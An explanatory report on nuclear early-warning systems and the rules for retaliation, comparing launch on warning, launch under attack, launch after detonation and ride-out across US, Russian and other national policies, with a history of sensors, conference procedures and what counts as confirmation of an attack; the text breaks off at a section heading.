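# Launching on warning or after confirmed impact: confirmation rules for nuclear retaliation and for automated warning systems

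## How a warning of nuclear attack reaches the people who can order retaliation

Every state with nuclear weapons must decide what evidence of an attack justifies retaliation. Under a policy of launch on warning, its leader can retaliate based on sensor reports while the attacking missiles are still in flight. The alternative is launch after detonation, which means waiting until a nuclear explosion on the country's own territory proves that the attack is real. Launch on warning could start a nuclear war over a false alarm, but waiting could let the first warheads destroy missiles, command posts or the leader before any order goes out. The argument over these rules dates from the Cold War and now extends to warning systems that use artificial intelligence and to retaliation systems that leave little to human choice.

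Both rules depend on an early-warning system, made up of the satellites, radars, computers and command centres that detect missile launches and report them to leaders. In the United States, the report has to reach the president. Amy Woolf (2021), in *Defense Primer*, a short guide for members of Congress, explains that only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and that neither the armed forces nor Congress can overrule the order. The American system is the easiest for outsiders to study, partly because false alerts in June 1980 led to a Senate inquiry into how it worked.

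### Satellites, radars and command centres

The motor of a large ballistic missile burns for some minutes after launch and gives off hundreds of kilowatts of infrared radiation. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress of ways to protect a new land-based missile, an attacker could hardly hide that signal from even a very distant satellite. Geosynchronous orbit, 22,300 miles up, is a convenient place for the satellite because it circles the Earth there in the time the Earth takes to turn. It therefore stays above the same spot and can watch a whole country the size of the Soviet Union by itself.

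Operators can use the infrared signal alone to count the launches, tell missile types apart by their brightness and roughly locate the launch sites. With several more minutes of data, they can estimate whether the missiles are heading only for the central United States, where the silos are, or for the coasts as well. They cannot yet tell whether the attacker has spared particular targets, which would be important to a president trying to judge the attacker's intentions.

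A satellite of this kind detects heat, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce infrared signatures much like those of missiles. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of the Senate inquiry, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how the system compared each signature with those from earlier Soviet launches.

Radar provides the second reading. It tracks the missile or warhead as a physical object, so whatever causes an error in an infrared sensor will not necessarily cause one in radar. The requirement that both report the same attack is called dual phenomenology. In 1980 the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would have been the first radars to detect Soviet land-based missiles. Pave Paws radars watched for missiles from submarines off the east and west coasts, and two older radars covered the Gulf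 of Mexico. A radar near the United States reports later than a satellite, perhaps 15 minutes after launch by the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate, but it predicts the points of impact far better, so operators could then say which groups of silos and which cities were under attack.

Other sensors detect the explosions themselves. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985), Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked on the 1981 study and later became secretary of defense, described sensors that the United States planned to put on its navigation satellites. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a flash with two peaks, and operators can locate the burst to within a fraction of a kilometre by comparing when the flash reaches several satellites. Carter expected these sensors to record the first submarine-launched warheads landing 10 to 20 minutes before the land-based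 missiles arrived.

All this data has to come together somewhere. In 1980 it went to four command posts:

- NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado
- Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles
- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon
- an alternate to the Pentagon centre, at Fort Ritchie in Maryland

The satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose staff analysed the data and passed on the results. In a submarine attack, duty officers at the other three posts could therefore compare a display of the direct sensor data with one from NORAD. They could not independently check the northern radars' tracking of land-based missiles in this way.

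The outline of the warning system has changed less than its equipment. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) is based on a partly censored instruction from 2011, which newer orders may have superseded. By 2011, newer infrared satellites were working alongside the old ones, several of the radars also guided missile defences, and the explosion sensors were in service. The instruction divides warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out a launch or an explosion from background noise such as solar glare or the aurora. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens anyone the system protects. Notification means sending the result to the command centres. The commander of NORAD still assesses any attack on North America and warns the two governments.

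### From the satellite to the president

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Bruce Blair (2019) set out the sequence minute by minute for a Russian missile attack. Blair was a missile launch officer who later became a leading critic of rapid launch. His timeline is an analyst's reconstruction and has no official standing. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is the successor to Strategic Air Command.

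| Minutes after launch | What happens, according to Blair |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume and sends the data to NORAD, STRATCOM, the Pentagon centre and other sites |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
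| 9 to 10 | The commander of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options for retaliation |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the list of likely targets |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 27 to 30 | The first warheads explode |

The time between the president's decision and the first explosions is spent sending the order and launching the missiles. On this timeline, the president is already on the line and has heard the options for retaliation before any radar has confirmed the satellite's report.

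### The conferences

When a reading is ambiguous, duty officers open a conference call rather than settle it alone. In 1980 there were three kinds of call, each with more senior people than the one before.

The missile display conference linked the duty officers at the four command posts. It ended when the commander of NORAD decided whether the data showed a threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, caused by natural phenomena or changes to the sensors. Another 147 conferences over the same eighteen months concerned detections that might have threatened North America.

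If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference. It included senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, and could order first steps to help the forces survive. The senators listed four of these conferences for 1979 and 1980. Three were false alarms. The fourth, in March 1980, began after Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as training. The sensors had detected the launch correctly, but it was unclear where one missile was going. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a memo to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, noted that launches from there were not unusual, but that this missile's "fan", the area in which it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the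 tip of Oregon.

If the threat persisted, the last step was a missile attack conference. The senators said that it would bring in all senior personnel, including the president, and that no one had ever convened one. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2024) describe a slightly different procedure, in which the commander of NORAD would open the conference and the most senior person on the line would then decide whether to bring in the president.

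On 6 October 1977, Jimmy Carter became the first president to take part in a simulated conference call about a nuclear attack. The planners chose an attack by land-based missiles because it would leave time for discussion, whereas a submarine attack would have left only minutes. More than 20 people were on the line. A deputy national security adviser later recalled a din of voices and Carter asking how he could take advice from people he did not know. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, soon told the Pentagon to limit the number of participants.

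It is not clear what became of the three conferences. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed refers to a "National Event" and a "National Threat" conference, but he does not say whether they replaced the older ones. Woolf describes a single emergency conference between the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military advisers. But Blair reports that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join speak only if the president asks for their views.

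Sources differ even on the contents of the "football", the case that an aide carries near the president at all times. Woolf says it holds both war plans and communications equipment. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says it holds only plans and that the president joins the conference over a separate secure network.

In 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater recommended that deciding whether the country is under attack stay separate from responding, because both jobs would be done under enormous pressure and require different judgements. According to Blair, by 2019 STRATCOM had become more central to assessing an attack and notifying the president, and its commander always briefs the president on the options for retaliation. NORAD still has its own role, but the separation looks weaker than the senators wanted.

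### How long the missiles take

A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The estimate was the same in 1980 as in Woolf's 2021 guide.

Submarines can fire from much closer. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that missiles from Soviet submarines stationed well forward would take 8 to 15 minutes to reach the central United States and 5 to 10 minutes to reach coastal targets such as Washington. Woolf estimates that missiles launched near American shores would take roughly 15 minutes, about half as long as a land-based missile. She does not specify the target or the submarine's distance, so the difference between her estimate and the 1981 ones is not evidence that flight times have increased.

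The larger change is that some weapons may arrive without warning. Blair thought that if stealthy Russian submarines fired stealthy cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, from off the US coast, the missiles would probably reach their targets undetected. Hayes also doubts that a system built around ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones. The ordinary workload has grown too. Hayes says the satellite ground station in Colorado typically detects 6 to 20 missiles in a quiet shift, compared with hundreds in a day during recent wars. There is no current public count of the detections that operators examine and dismiss.

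### What would survive a first strike

A first strike here means an attack intended to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Warning matters much more for some of those forces than for others.

Land-based missiles are kept in silos, hardened underground shafts whose positions the attacker knows. By 1981 Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to convince Congress and the Defense Department that the silos were increasingly vulnerable. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that Soviet submarines near the coast lacked the numbers and accuracy to destroy the silos, so the main danger came from Soviet land-based missiles. That leaves close to the full half hour before the silos are hit. A missile in a silo cannot move, so warning saves it only if someone launches it, and nobody can recall it after launch.

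Bombers are easier to destroy on the runway than in the air, and submarine missiles could reach their bases within minutes, so their crews need immediate warning. Unlike missiles, bombers can take off without committing anyone to an attack. Carter describes crews flying north to assigned positions, waiting there for an order, and returning to base if none comes. Strategic Air Command would therefore send crews to start their engines on evidence that later proved worthless, which Hart and Goldwater considered prudent.

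Submarines at sea survive by staying hidden, so they do not need fast orders or reliable warning to survive. They are hard to communicate with, however, because seawater blocks nearly all radio. Very low frequencies can penetrate it, but an attacker could easily destroy the large shore transmitters that send them. In the 1980s, the US Navy planned to rely in wartime on relay aircraft trailing antennas several miles long.

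Command posts were the most vulnerable. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it would be difficult to build a fixed bunker that could withstand even an inaccurate submarine-launched missile. The United States responded by putting command posts in aircraft. An attacker in the 1980s could not target one in flight, but on the ground it was as exposed as any bomber. Its crew needed several minutes to board and take off, and a submarine's missile could arrive within 10 minutes of launch. A country could therefore still have most of its weapons after the first 15 minutes but have trouble ordering their use.

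### The two errors

The Office of Technology Assessment said that no safeguard could entirely rule out either launching missiles when there is no attack or failing to launch them when an attack is real.

Missed launches and false reports can both begin in the sensors, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A detector set to respond to faint signals will miss fewer launches but report more things that are not launches. According to the 2011 instruction, the balance is adjustable, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". The US military sets that balance differently for different purposes. For short-range missiles aimed at troops overseas, commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster, a policy they call "assured" warning. For an attack on North America, according to Hayes, the instruction repeatedly calls for "unambiguous" information, a standard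 he considers unrealistic.

A false report leads to a launch only if the people who receive it believe it and act on it, which they did not do in June 1980. An accurate report can also go unanswered if the command posts have been destroyed or the president cannot be reached. The Office of Technology Assessment believed that engineers could make the sensors, command posts and communication links almost impossible for an enemy to disrupt. But it was not confident that a president, or anyone else with the authority to order a launch, would always be in contact with these systems in the few minutes available.

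## The response rules: on warning, under attack, after detonation, after riding out the attack

A leader told that missiles are on the way could retaliate at any time from the first satellite report until long after the last warhead has landed. Each rule for retaliation narrows that span by requiring certain evidence before a launch. Military planners call evidence of missiles already in flight "tactical warning". "Strategic warning" comes earlier, from intelligence that the other side is preparing to attack, for example by dispersing its forces. Launching on strategic warning alone would be a pre-emptive first strike, so these rules don't cover it.

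| Rule | Evidence required | Earliest launch | Latest launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch on warning | Sensor reports of missiles in flight | Minutes after the attacker's launch | Before the first warhead explodes |
| Launch under attack, as the US Joint Chiefs of Staff define it | Tactical warning of a strategic nuclear attack on the United States | Minutes after the attacker's launch | Before the first impact |
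| Launch after detonation | A confirmed nuclear explosion on the country's own territory | As soon as someone confirms the explosion | No fixed limit |
| Ride-out | The attack has ended | After the last warheads have landed | No fixed limit |

*No Launch on Warning*, a paper Phillips wrote for a Canadian disarmament network, defines launch on warning as a policy that requires a decision early enough for missiles to leave before any incoming warhead explodes. The leader may still decide not to launch.

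Launch after detonation means waiting for the first nuclear explosion, but it sets no deadline for launching after that. Phillips thought that missiles could still leave within about a minute of the explosion. Ride-out is stricter because the leader also waits for the attack to finish. With a delayed order, the leader decides on warning, but the order is carried out later and can be cancelled in between.

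### Two meanings of "launch under attack"

In the late 1970s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff added "launch under attack", another term for launch on warning, to their dictionary of military terms. The entry, quoted by the National Security Archive (2019), describes it as carrying out the nuclear war plan after tactical warning of a strategic nuclear attack on the United States and "prior to first impact".

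Many readers take "launch under attack" to mean launching after bombs have hit rather than before, because "under attack" suggests that the bombs have already landed. *Let's go No-LOW*, a 2004 article against launch on warning, attributes this reading to Russian military experts in its endnotes. It cites Valery Yarynich, a specialist in nuclear command systems, for the view that the American term means retaliating once nuclear explosions have been confirmed.

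The American military helped create the confusion by using "launch under attack" for launches both before and after the first explosion. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020), written by a former launch officer, describes how presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the country's leaders. The commanders could act only after confirmed nuclear strikes by an identified enemy. Blair told the National Security Archive that they would not have waited for evidence of massive destruction, and that Strategic Air Command called this delayed response "launch under attack".

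Other versions fall between the two. In 1975, analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the air force, studied a "launch under attack assessment". They wanted more authoritative evidence than a satellite warning, and asked whether it should include confirmed reports of explosions on American soil. Phillips mentions another usage, in which launch on warning relies on one sensor system and launch under attack requires confirmation from a second, still before impact. He thought this distinction unreliable, because if one system lost contact there would be great pressure to act on the other alone.

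Even historians of the subject have used the term both ways. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, applied it to a 1960 recommendation to retaliate only after confirmed explosions. The National Security Archive's 2019 update of his collection gives the Joint Chiefs' definition but still uses "launch under attack" for a 1958 scenario in which bombs are already falling.

According to Phillips, military spokespeople have at times denied having a policy of launch on warning and said that their policy was launch under attack. The official definition of launch under attack does not commit them to waiting for an explosion, though someone who took the phrase in its everyday sense would think it did.

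### How the option entered the American war plan

In 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower approved Positive Control, the system that let bombers take off on warning and wait for orders. As Burr explains, the crews would circle at set points in the Arctic, near Soviet territory. Ballistic missiles could not be launched on warning and then held to wait for orders.

Officials disagreed from the start about launching missiles on warning. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, briefed Eisenhower on sensors that could give enough warning to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. A year later, the National Security Council's Planning Board doubted that any warning system would be good enough for that. The radars then under construction would give at most 15 minutes' notice, and the board thought it "essential" to avoid launching missiles on a false warning. It wanted a reliable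 alarm that would report actual hits.

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under President John F. Kennedy, said rapid launch was feasible but appears to have opposed it as policy. In 1961 he told a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, consult the president and launch every bomber on alert and some of the missiles. But according to a witness, McNamara was furious when a general argued that new infrared satellites would make launch on warning possible. He replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

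The Minuteman was nevertheless built to launch quickly. In October 1962 the secretary of the air force told Kennedy that the first 20 missiles could all be launched in 30 seconds once they were on normal alert.

In 1968, fear of a "pindown" attack gave Strategic Air Command's planners another reason to launch quickly. In such an attack, Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the American silos to stop the missiles from taking off. The planners considered launching on warning the best military response but "politically unacceptable".

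The Nixon White House also rejected the idea in public. A briefing paper from 1969 called it "dangerous and irresponsible" because the sensors were unreliable. Half of the first reports from one type of long-range radar were false, although the paper forecast perhaps one false alarm a year from the new warning satellites. In 1970, at arms control talks with the Soviet Union, the chief American negotiator warned against firing missiles solely on a possibly mistaken reading of warning signals. He quoted the secretary of defense's hope that no administration would adopt such a strategy.

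The new satellites came into service soon afterwards. Blair recalls practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974.

At a National Security Council meeting in 1975, Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone". Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and top Pentagon officials preferred to leave Soviet leaders unsure whether it was American policy. The Pentagon also considered publicly launching a Minuteman missile from a test base in California in response to data from a warning satellite, but the deputy secretary of defense cancelled the demonstration.

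Under President Jimmy Carter, the Pentagon examined whether rapid launch could solve the growing vulnerability of the silos. A 1978 study accepted that it might strengthen deterrence by making a Soviet first strike riskier, but did not consider it a substitute for a better-protected missile force. The study argued that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but that policy should not require such a quick decision. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, treated the option as an interim measure. It entered the war plan on 1 October 1979, at first using only Minuteman missiles. During the 1980s, planners expanded it to include bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

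William Odom, the White House aide who would later report on the Kuril Islands alert, wanted the option withdrawn. He thought the warning system was not good enough to show that the silos were under attack. Some of the American missiles would also be aimed at silos that the Soviet Union had already emptied. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first salvo could destroy many of the warheads in the second. His advice seems to have gone no further than Brzezinski.

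Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear strategy required prepared options for launch on warning but did not make it the country's policy. Under President Ronald Reagan's more guarded 1981 directive, the United States was not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but was to keep Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do. Recallable bombers had to be ready to take off on warning.

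The Pentagon doubted whether the option would work at all. A report from mid-1981 examined a submarine attack on the command system in which missiles would begin hitting command posts only three and a half minutes after the first one left the water. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time.

### Having the option and intending to use it

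The clearest official promise to wait came in 1997, after President Bill Clinton signed a new directive on nuclear strategy. Press reports suggested that the directive still allowed retaliation on warning, but Robert Bell, a senior official at the National Security Council, said that this was wrong. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Issues New Guidelines on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Doctrine* quotes him as saying that the United States would confirm an attack "with actual detonations before retaliating". U.S. forces were to be able to absorb a nuclear strike and still have enough left to deter one.

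Taken literally, Bell's words described launch after detonation. But he also said the United States had always had the "technical capability" to launch on warning. The directive is classified, as the Federation of American Scientists' *PDD/NSC 60 Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy Guidance* (1997) notes, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains the rule he described.

American forces remained able to launch without waiting for an attack to land. Brookings' *Nuclear Arms Control at a Crossroads* (2000) estimated that the United States could launch about 2,700 strategic warheads within minutes and Russia 2,100. Both countries regularly practised launching after detecting an attack and before the warheads arrived.

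Those facts do not prove that Bell was wrong, because a state can keep a capability that it does not plan to use. It can have missiles ready to launch within minutes and a plan for launching them on warning, but also enough submarines at sea that it does not depend on that plan. These capabilities do not determine what the president would do, and the state has a policy of launch after detonation only if the president intends to wait. Even a sincere intention to wait would not bind the next president, or prevent the same president from choosing differently in a crisis.

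Preparations can also influence the choice. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of America's strategic nuclear forces, as saying that official policy assumed the country could accept the first wave of an attack, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted". In Butler's account, the procedures pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. A declaration that the country does not rely on early launch is therefore weak evidence of how a real conference with the president would go.

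In 2013, President Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in planning. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* explains that his administration considered a disarming surprise attack much less likely than during the Cold War. But the Pentagon had to retain the ability to launch under attack if the president ordered it. The federation uses the term for a launch after detection, consistent with the Joint Chiefs' definition.

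The Biden administration took a similar position in 2022. Its policy was that American forces could withstand an initial attack, so presidents need not rely on launch under attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. A warning also does not oblige the president to launch. Biden reportedly issued new classified guidance in April 2024. *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (Mount and Kristensen, 2024) describes it as the fourth revision since the end of the Cold War.

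President Donald Trump's second administration has not yet published a replacement. In March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators that he planned no new Nuclear Posture Review, the usual formal statement of policy. He considered the 2018 review sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", which will probably give more weight to regional nuclear options, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

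Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of STRATCOM, discussed the review in August. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports their confirmation that declared policy will stay the same, but does not mention launch under attack. The review will lead to new presidential guidance, and the administration must send Congress a summary 60 days before any changes take effect.

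The United States currently keeps the option of launching before impact but says it does not need to rely on it. This position is weaker than Bell's statement that retaliation would come only after explosions.

### Russia's two kinds of retaliation

Russian strategists have separate names for retaliation before and after impact. In a retaliatory-meeting strike (*otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*), the defender launches its missiles while the attacker's are still in flight, so the two salvos pass each other. A retaliatory strike (*otvetnyy udar*) comes after the attacker's weapons have landed. Soviet engineers built the automatic command system called Perimeter for this second kind of strike.

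According to the National Security Archive, Soviet officials at first thought launch on warning was impossible because their early-warning system was too poor. Retaliating after riding out an attack would also give leaders more time to decide. Blair argued that launch on warning later became central to Soviet strategy as the sensors improved, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture.

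Missiles that launch quickly could be used to retaliate either on warning or after a strike, so the speed of Soviet missiles does not settle the argument. American intelligence told President Carter that up to 70 per cent of the Soviet land-based force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Podvig told the archive that some missiles could also launch two and a half to three minutes after withstanding a nuclear strike, including a 90-second pause and 60 seconds for the launch.

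Russia's current position is clearer. The archive interprets remarks by President Vladimir Putin in October 2018 as strong evidence of a policy of counterstrike on warning. Russia's published doctrine, *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence*, supports this interpretation. The 2020 version lists reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. This condition does not require an explosion or evidence that the missiles carry nuclear warheads.

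The 2024 revision kept that condition and added another for aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons, which requires reliable data on a massive launch and on the weapons crossing Russia's border. The doctrine does not define reliable data. It describes when Russia could use nuclear weapons but does not commit the president to using them, so Russia too has left the decision open.

### Britain, France and India

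Phillips thought that states with smaller arsenals did not launch on warning, but he gave no country-by-country evidence. These states' published policies mostly leave the question open. China is moving towards what its military calls an early-warning counterstrike, which would make it an exception.

Britain's forces are the least suited to a quick response. Its nuclear weapons are all on submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. The government has said the missiles are not aimed at any country and that firing them would normally require several days' notice. Each prime minister writes sealed instructions for the submarine commanders to follow if an attack destroys the government. These arrangements suit retaliation after an attack, but Britain is deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons and has not promised to wait for an explosion.

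France also keeps a submarine at sea, so it could retaliate after a first strike. But it reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, including in a single "final warning" strike to show an enemy that France's vital interests are at stake. A country that keeps this right has not committed itself to launching only after detonation, even if its submarines would allow it to wait.

India comes closest to such a commitment. Its 2003 policy statement allows nuclear use only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere, with a separate exception for major biological or chemical attacks. The statement does not specify whether a nuclear attack begins when the missiles are launched or when the first one explodes. The natural reading is that India would wait to be hit, but a promise not to use nuclear weapons first does not automatically exclude launch on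 warning.

### Three hard cases

The definitions are clearest when an attack begins with one large salvo and every warhead lands at about the same time, but real attacks may not follow this pattern.

Suppose a submarine-launched warhead explodes on an American city while hundreds of land-based missiles are still in flight. Under the Joint Chiefs' definition, it is now too late for launch under attack because the first impact has happened, although in the everyday sense of the phrase it has only just become possible. Under launch after detonation, the president could order the silo missiles to launch at once. Ashton Carter estimated that the land-based warheads would still be at least 10 minutes away, so waiting for the first explosion would not necessarily mean losing the silos. It could still mean losing the president, and in a pindown attack the early explosions would be meant to keep the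 silo missiles from launching.

The explosion would show that one warhead was real, but not that the other missiles on the screen were. The wording of the rules is also ambiguous if the warhead explodes high above the country to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. That would be a detonation without an impact, and it is unclear whether it would count as being "on" the country's territory. A usable rule would have to specify whether such an explosion counts.

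Blair considered anti-satellite weapons a growing threat to early warning. If someone attacks the warning satellites, but no missiles have been detected and there has been no nuclear explosion on the ground, none of the four rules permits a launch. Even a nuclear explosion in space would not meet the test for launch after detonation. Losing the satellites would hurt a country that planned to launch on warning much more than one that planned to wait, provided the waiting country could still detect explosions from the ground.

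But a government might respond under a different part of its policy. The 2018 American review included attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances. Russia's doctrine has a similar condition for attacks on critical state or military facilities that would disrupt its nuclear response. Using nuclear weapons on either ground would be first use unless the attack on the satellites had been nuclear. A promise to wait for detonation before retaliating would therefore not cover such use.

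Launch on warning could permit a response to a single missile of unknown origin before it lands, but the usual reason for haste is weak, because one missile cannot destroy a large nuclear force. It could still kill the country's leaders. The Joint Chiefs' definition requires a "strategic nuclear attack", and early sensor data may not show whether a lone missile is one. In 1995, Russian officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin to what turned out to be a scientific rocket from Norway. Phillips points out that the rocket could not have started a nuclear war under launch after detonation, because it carried no weapon to detonate. Newer missiles that can change direction in flight make such cases harder to judge, and Blair reports that Presidents George W. Bush and Obama were both notified of ambiguous threats as they happened.

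If the missile did explode, the president would know that the attack was nuclear but might still not know who was responsible. The Cold War instructions to American commanders required an identified enemy as well as a confirmed strike. Launch after detonation, as usually defined, doesn't require an identified enemy, and it would need to before it could govern retaliation for a single-missile attack.

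## What counts as confirmation

"Confirmation" of an attack can refer to at least four kinds of evidence: another report from the same type of sensor, a report from a sensor that works on different physics, an officer's judgement that the report is plausible, and a detected nuclear explosion. Robert Bell meant waiting for explosions when he said in 1997 that the United States would confirm an attack before retaliating. Officers in a warning centre can also call an attack confirmed when a radar agrees with a satellite, long before anything explodes. Each kind of evidence catches mistakes that the others can miss, so a rule that requires confirmation is unclear unless it specifies which kind is needed.

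### A second satellite or a radar

The simplest check is a second sensor of the same type. Two American infrared satellites can watch one area from different angles, which gives "stereo" coverage. Under the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed, the units that warn American forces overseas can rate their satellite coverage of an area "green" only if all of it is stereo. The second view lets the units locate a missile's plume in three dimensions. It also guards against a fault in one satellite or sunlight hitting one telescope at a bad angle.

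Stereo coverage helps less when the heat is real but doesn't come from a missile. For example, warning satellites can detect the afterburners of jet aircraft, and a second infrared satellite would detect the same heat. Data from both satellites also pass through the same control station in Colorado, so a software fault there could affect both.

Two messages may report the same observation. The warning system sends each detection over a fast link and again over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and a computer has to delete the extra copy. Operators can also report one missile under two track numbers by mistake. The instruction calls this a "double release" and requires them to cancel one of the reports immediately.

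Dual phenomenology removes more of these errors, because a radar will find no missile to track when an infrared sensor has picked up an afterburner. The instruction rates infrared and radar coverage separately, as green for at least 75 per cent of the defined threat area, yellow for 25 per cent up to 75, and red for less than 25. Even with a green rating, one type of sensor may therefore not cover up to a quarter of the area, and a missile there might never be reported by both types.

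Some weapons are hard to confirm this way wherever they come from. Bombers and cruise missiles have weak infrared signatures compared with the heavy plume of a ballistic missile, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation study of China's warning system.

A second sensor that reports nothing can also mislead. *Route To Armageddon* (Postol, 2022), a set of slides about Russia's early-warning system, shows how a nuclear explosion at high altitude could blind a radar. X-rays from the explosion would ionise the air 60 to 80 kilometres up, and this layer would absorb the radar's signal. If a satellite reports missiles and the radar reports nothing, there may be no attack, or the attack may have begun by blinding the radar.

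The passages that Hayes quotes from the instruction define dual phenomenology as a capability the warning system should have. Richter and Tom go further and describe it as something the American military requires before it retaliates. But the quoted passages don't forbid a president from acting on the satellites alone, so the second sensor is a safeguard only if the president waits for it.

### Judging whether an attack is plausible

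People in the warning centres also ask whether a reported attack makes sense. The 2011 instruction makes staff at the Missile Warning Center responsible for deciding whether a launch reported overseas is real. They use all available information and tell commanders which data they know to be wrong.

A list of planned launches helps. The instruction has a separate category for scheduled American and Canadian launches, including foreign rockets that use the two countries' test ranges. Notice from other governments would also help. But according to Korda's review for the Federation of American Scientists, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026), the Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese military, from December 2025, found that Beijing was not interested in discussing such an arrangement with the United States.

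Officers can also consider the size of the attack. Two or three missiles would make little sense as a disarming first strike, and officers have doubted past alarms partly for this reason.

Judgement of this kind adds the officers' existing beliefs about the chance of an attack, not a new measurement. This helps in peacetime, when that chance is tiny, but in a crisis the same reasoning makes a false alarm easier to believe. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, lists better detection of an adversary's preparations among the ways to give a president more time. Such intelligence could also improve the officers' judgement, but forces dispersing because they fear an attack can look much like forces about to launch one.

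### Detecting the explosion

Other events are harder to mistake for a nuclear explosion than for a missile launch. The satellite sensors that Carter described in 1985 now have their own processing system, which reports to every user of strategic missile warning. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, an article on the weaknesses of American attack warning, lists these sensors as a third element of the warning system, alongside radars and infrared satellites. It also criticises the habit of classifying anything to do with detecting nuclear explosions.

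Instruments on the ground detect other effects of the explosion. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of molecules in the air, and the moving electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse that distant radio stations can pick up almost at once. Lightning also produces radio pulses, so operators need to examine the shape of the signal or compare it with another sensor's. Seismic stations record the shock in the ground. The fastest waves travel at roughly 8 kilometres a second over long distances, so a station 1,000 kilometres away would record them about two minutes later. But an explosion high in the air barely shakes the ground, so a seismic station might miss it.

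In the 1960s the United States also had something close to the alarm for actual hits that the Planning Board had wanted. The Bomb Alarm System placed optical sensors around roughly a hundred military bases and cities and connected them by telegraph line to the main command posts. The sensors detected the flash of a nuclear explosion, which travels at the speed of light, so they could send a signal before the blast wave destroyed them. The displays distinguished between a sensor that had reported a flash and one that had gone dead, because either a bomb or a power cut could cause a dead line.

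Explosion sensors can still leave doubt about whether a nuclear explosion occurred. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash far south of Africa, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A White House panel of scientists concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence analysts thought it was, and no government has admitted to a test.

Confirming that a nuclear explosion occurred doesn't establish who was responsible. Sensors can give the explosion's time, place and approximate size. If a missile delivered the bomb, satellite and radar tracks may lead back to a launch site. A site on land usually shows which country the missile came from, but not whether its government ordered the launch. A launch point in the ocean doesn't identify the submarine. A bomb hidden in a ship or lorry leaves no track, and collecting its debris and comparing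 it with known weapon designs could take days or longer.

The instruction requires an assessment of every detonation, regardless of what commanders concluded about earlier ones. The commander of STRATCOM assesses detonations above the atmosphere, and those elsewhere if the responsible command cannot.

### How much a second sensor adds

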